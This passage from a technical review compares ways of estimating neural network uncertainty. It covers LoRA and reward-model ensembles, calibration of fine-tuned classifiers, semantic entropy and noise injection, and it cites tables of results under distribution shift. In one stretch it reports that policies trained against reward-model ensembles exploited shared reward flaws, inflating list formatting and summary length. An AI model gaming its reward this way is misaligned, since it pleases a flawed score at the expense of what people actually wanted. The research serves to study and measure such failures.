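*Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes LoRA ensembles, which train several adapters independently on one frozen model, and credits them with much of the accuracy and calibration benefit of a full ensemble. For a frozen 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, which holds 16.8 million numbers, a rank-8 adapter trains two matrices, A and B, that together hold only 65,536. But in standard LoRA, B starts at zero, so every member begins as the same function.

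In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used reward models to measure how much sharing a pretrained starting point matters. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model or to choose among its answers. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from different random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each five times on human preferences. This gave 25 reward models for each task and size. On familiar data, they were almost equally accurate. The largest models, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% accuracy on a summarization task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

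The researchers then had a language model write up to 64 summaries of each text and used one reward model to choose the best. Choosing the highest score out of many favors unusual summaries that the reward model overrates, so it creates a distribution shift. The table compares pairs of the largest reward models:

| | Same pretraining, different fine-tuning | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs choosing the same summary out of 16 | 56.7% | 40.0% |
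| Pairs choosing the same summary out of 64 | 43.3% | 26.2% |
| Second model's average score for the first model's choice out of 64 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

The reward model that made the choice gave it an average score of 2.88. Reward models with different pretraining scored it 0.53 lower, while those with the same pretraining scored it only 0.25 lower. Comparing only models with the same pretraining would therefore miss about half of the difference.

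Eisenstein and colleagues next chose summaries by the average score of five reward models. They used a larger reward model to measure how often the chosen summary was better than one taken from the language model without selection. This win rate was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining but were fine-tuned from different seeds, and 90.0% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. For helpful replies in a conversation, the rates were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%. Different fine-tuning seeds thus gave 43% of the improvement from separate pretraining on summaries and 70% on replies. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the others, so it may have shared some of their errors. In a second evaluation, by a separate language model, separate pretraining again helped with summaries, but the two kinds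 of ensemble did not differ significantly on replies.

Even the separately pretrained members made some of the same mistakes. When the researchers used an ensemble's scores to train the conversation model, the share of replies written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. In the summarization task, training doubled the average length of the summaries. The reward models all gave higher scores to lists and longer summaries, so disagreement among them did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that MC dropout may fail in the same way, because it does not measure distance from the training data either, but they did not test it.

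*RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty and finds that the model's size and initial weights matter most. One method trains several small networks, called heads, on the features from a single pretrained model. A penalty in the training loss keeps each head close to its own random starting weights. In the linear unit, such a penalty would preserve the members' differences in directions the data do not cover, whereas ordinary weight decay would remove them. The penalty cannot make the features themselves differ, because every head receives the same ones.

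### Better calibration after fine-tuning

For image classifiers, pretraining may improve calibration more than it harms ensemble diversity. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 240 networks from scratch and fine-tuned another 180 classifiers from foundation models, which are large pretrained models intended for many tasks. The foundation models were DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and MAE, plus BiomedCLIP for the medical datasets. They tested the fine-tuned classifiers on the same eight tasks with natural shifts.

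The fine-tuned classifiers were substantially better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, even when those networks had received one of the best post-training corrections. The improvement was especially large in Brier score, partly because the fine-tuned classifiers were also more accurate. A further test indicated that the improvement came from pretraining rather than from the models' larger size.

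Pretrained models still benefited from calibration corrections. Temperature scaling with some unrelated texture images gave the best average calibration across familiar and shifted data on six of the eight tasks. Ensembles of three fine-tuned classifiers were better calibrated than their members and gave the best results in the study. However, these results don't show how well ensembles work when all members start from the same pretrained weights. Roschewitz and colleagues drew the members at random from the whole pool, so a single ensemble could combine CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE, which differ in their pretraining data and methods.

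Roschewitz and colleagues did not test MC dropout. Seligmann and colleagues found that pretrained ensembles kept their advantage over MC dropout on three image tasks but lost it on text. Ensembles can therefore keep their advantage even when their members start from the same pretrained model.

### Does disagreement shrink as models grow?

Even separately trained ensemble members may disagree less when each one is large. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, explains the idea with ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. Suppose four networks give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2. Their average is 0.5 and their disagreement, measured as mutual information, is 0.28. If we pair the first with the second and the third with the fourth, both pairs average 0.5. Averaging within each pair hides the disagreement between its networks, so the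 measured disagreement falls to zero, while predictive entropy stays at 0.69.

Kirsch tested this by grouping 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 in different ways, from 24 single networks to two ensembles of 12. As the groups grew, the disagreement between them on SVHN house numbers fell. The AUROC for detecting those images also fell, but more slowly.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network may average over many internal parts in a similar way. In ensembles of ten small networks trained on handwritten digits, members disagreed less as the networks became wider, both on digits and on pictures of clothing. Accuracy stayed about the same, and the AUROC for telling clothing from digits improved slightly. Disagreement can shrink on every input without making the ranking worse, although a fixed threshold would then flag fewer inputs. However, Kirsch cites earlier work by Fellaji and Pennerath in which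 detection got much worse for similar networks trained on CIFAR-10.

Kirsch looked for the hidden parts by training masks that selected ten different subnetworks from one wide digit classifier. These subnetworks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks did. But the subnetworks' predictive entropy was worse at detecting images of clothing than the original network's, and Kirsch accepts that the results do not prove the explanation.

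The reward models do not show the same trend. Pairs with different pretraining chose the same summary out of 64 in 30.3% of cases at 220 million parameters, 26.0% at 770 million and 26.2% at 3 billion. For pairs with the same pretraining, agreement fell from 58.9% to 43.3%, so the larger models disagreed more. Agreement on a top choice is a different measure from mutual information, and the larger models were deeper as well as wider. Still, disagreement does not necessarily vanish in large models.

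### Several answers or several models

Language models have another source of variation, because the software usually picks each next token at random according to probabilities the model assigns. Asking the same question ten times can therefore produce ten different answers from the same weights. If the answers conflict, the model's uncertainty is probably high.

*Code-MUE* (2026), which applies this idea to computer code, calls it closely related to MC dropout. Both methods repeat a prediction, but only dropout changes the network between passes. Sampling more answers only improves the estimate of one network's probabilities. A ten-class classifier gives these probabilities directly in its softmax output, but a language model has far too many possible answers to list.

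Answer sampling can therefore miss a mistake that comparing several models would reveal. If a model gives the same false answer 98% of the time, ten samples will usually all match. A second model that favors a different answer would reveal the uncertainty. Sampled answers can also differ when none of them is wrong, as when a user asks for the name of any fruit.

Different wording is a further complication, because two answers can mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which *Random-Set Large Language Models* (2025) attributes to Kuhn and colleagues, groups answers by meaning before calculating entropy:

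H = −Σ_c p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers with meaning c. Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France ten times. It writes "Paris" four times, "It is Paris" three times, "The capital is Paris" twice and "Lyon" once. Treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 1.28. Grouping the nine answers that mean Paris reduces it to 0.33.

Grouping by meaning works less well for code, where two very different programs can do the same thing and a tiny change can be a serious error. *Code-MUE* instead runs the generated programs and compares how they behave. This doesn't require access to the model's weights, so it works with commercial models available only through an online service. MC dropout can't be used on such models unless the provider offers it.

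Liu, Pourreza and colleagues tested whether varying the model as well as sampling its answers improves uncertainty estimates. For each answer, they added random numbers between 0 and a chosen limit to the outputs of the model's upper layers, then sampled tokens as usual. They sampled ten answers from Llama-2-7B-chat to each of 1,319 school mathematics problems and calculated the entropy of the final answers to each problem. The entropy separated problems the model got wrong from those it got right with an AUROC of 0.716 with answer sampling alone and 0.761 with the added noise, while accuracy barely changed.

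The noise raised the average AUROC for all six models on all three datasets tested, by between almost zero and 0.067. On a set of trivia questions, it raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.757 to 0.772. A simpler entropy score, based on token probabilities, did better both without noise (0.793) and with it (0.799).

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues interpret the extra variation as epistemic uncertainty, but the objection to dropout's spread applies here too. The user sets the size of the noise, and nothing in the procedure makes it larger where the model had less training data. In their main tests, Liu and colleagues chose the noise level using held-out questions from each dataset, so the results do not show how well the method would work on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

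### Language models under shift

At least one study has compared these methods directly on computer code. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Awareness of Large Language Models Under Code Distribution Shifts*, applied MC dropout, ensembles and other methods to CodeLlama, a language model for programming. They tested three kinds of change in the code at several strengths. The methods generally improved calibration and error detection, but their ranking depended on which measure was used.

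Tests of other LoRA-based methods show how far calibration can deteriorate. *C-LoRA* (2025) proposes an adapter whose uncertainty depends on the input. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on simple science questions, then tested it on harder school science questions and on chemistry and physics. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) later tested the same method on Llama3.1-8B:

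| Questions | Accuracy, LLaMA2-7B | ECE, LLaMA2-7B | Accuracy, Llama3.1-8B | ECE, Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder school science | 65.1% | 0.088 | 81.6% | 0.071 |
| Chemistry | 41.0% | 0.125 | 45.6% | 0.265 |
| Physics | 31.0% | 0.182 | 40.4% | 0.303 |

On the familiar questions, the Llama3.1-8B version had an ECE of 0.065, so the mild shift hardly affected it, while chemistry and physics raised its ECE at least fourfold. The newer model was more accurate on all three sets but much worse calibrated on the two hardest. These results show that a model can be highly accurate on familiar questions and still be poorly calibrated on unfamiliar ones. They do not prove that a stronger model makes calibration worse, because they come from separate papers whose settings may differ.

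*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) tests dropout as a baseline on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but without a deliberate distribution shift. On a set of mathematics problems, dropout had an ECE of 0.119, about twice that of the paper's proposed method. The paper also estimates that training a deep ensemble takes about three times the peak memory of training one model, which becomes prohibitive above roughly 30 billion parameters.

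None of the studies described here compares MC dropout with an ensemble of separately pretrained language models under distribution shift. Eisenstein and colleagues used such ensembles but did not test dropout, and Liu, Pourreza and colleagues tested dropout only for its effect on accuracy. None of the studies compares semantic entropy with both MC dropout and an ensemble on shifted questions, either. The rankings from image classifiers are therefore weak evidence about which method would best detect when a large language model is outside its competence.
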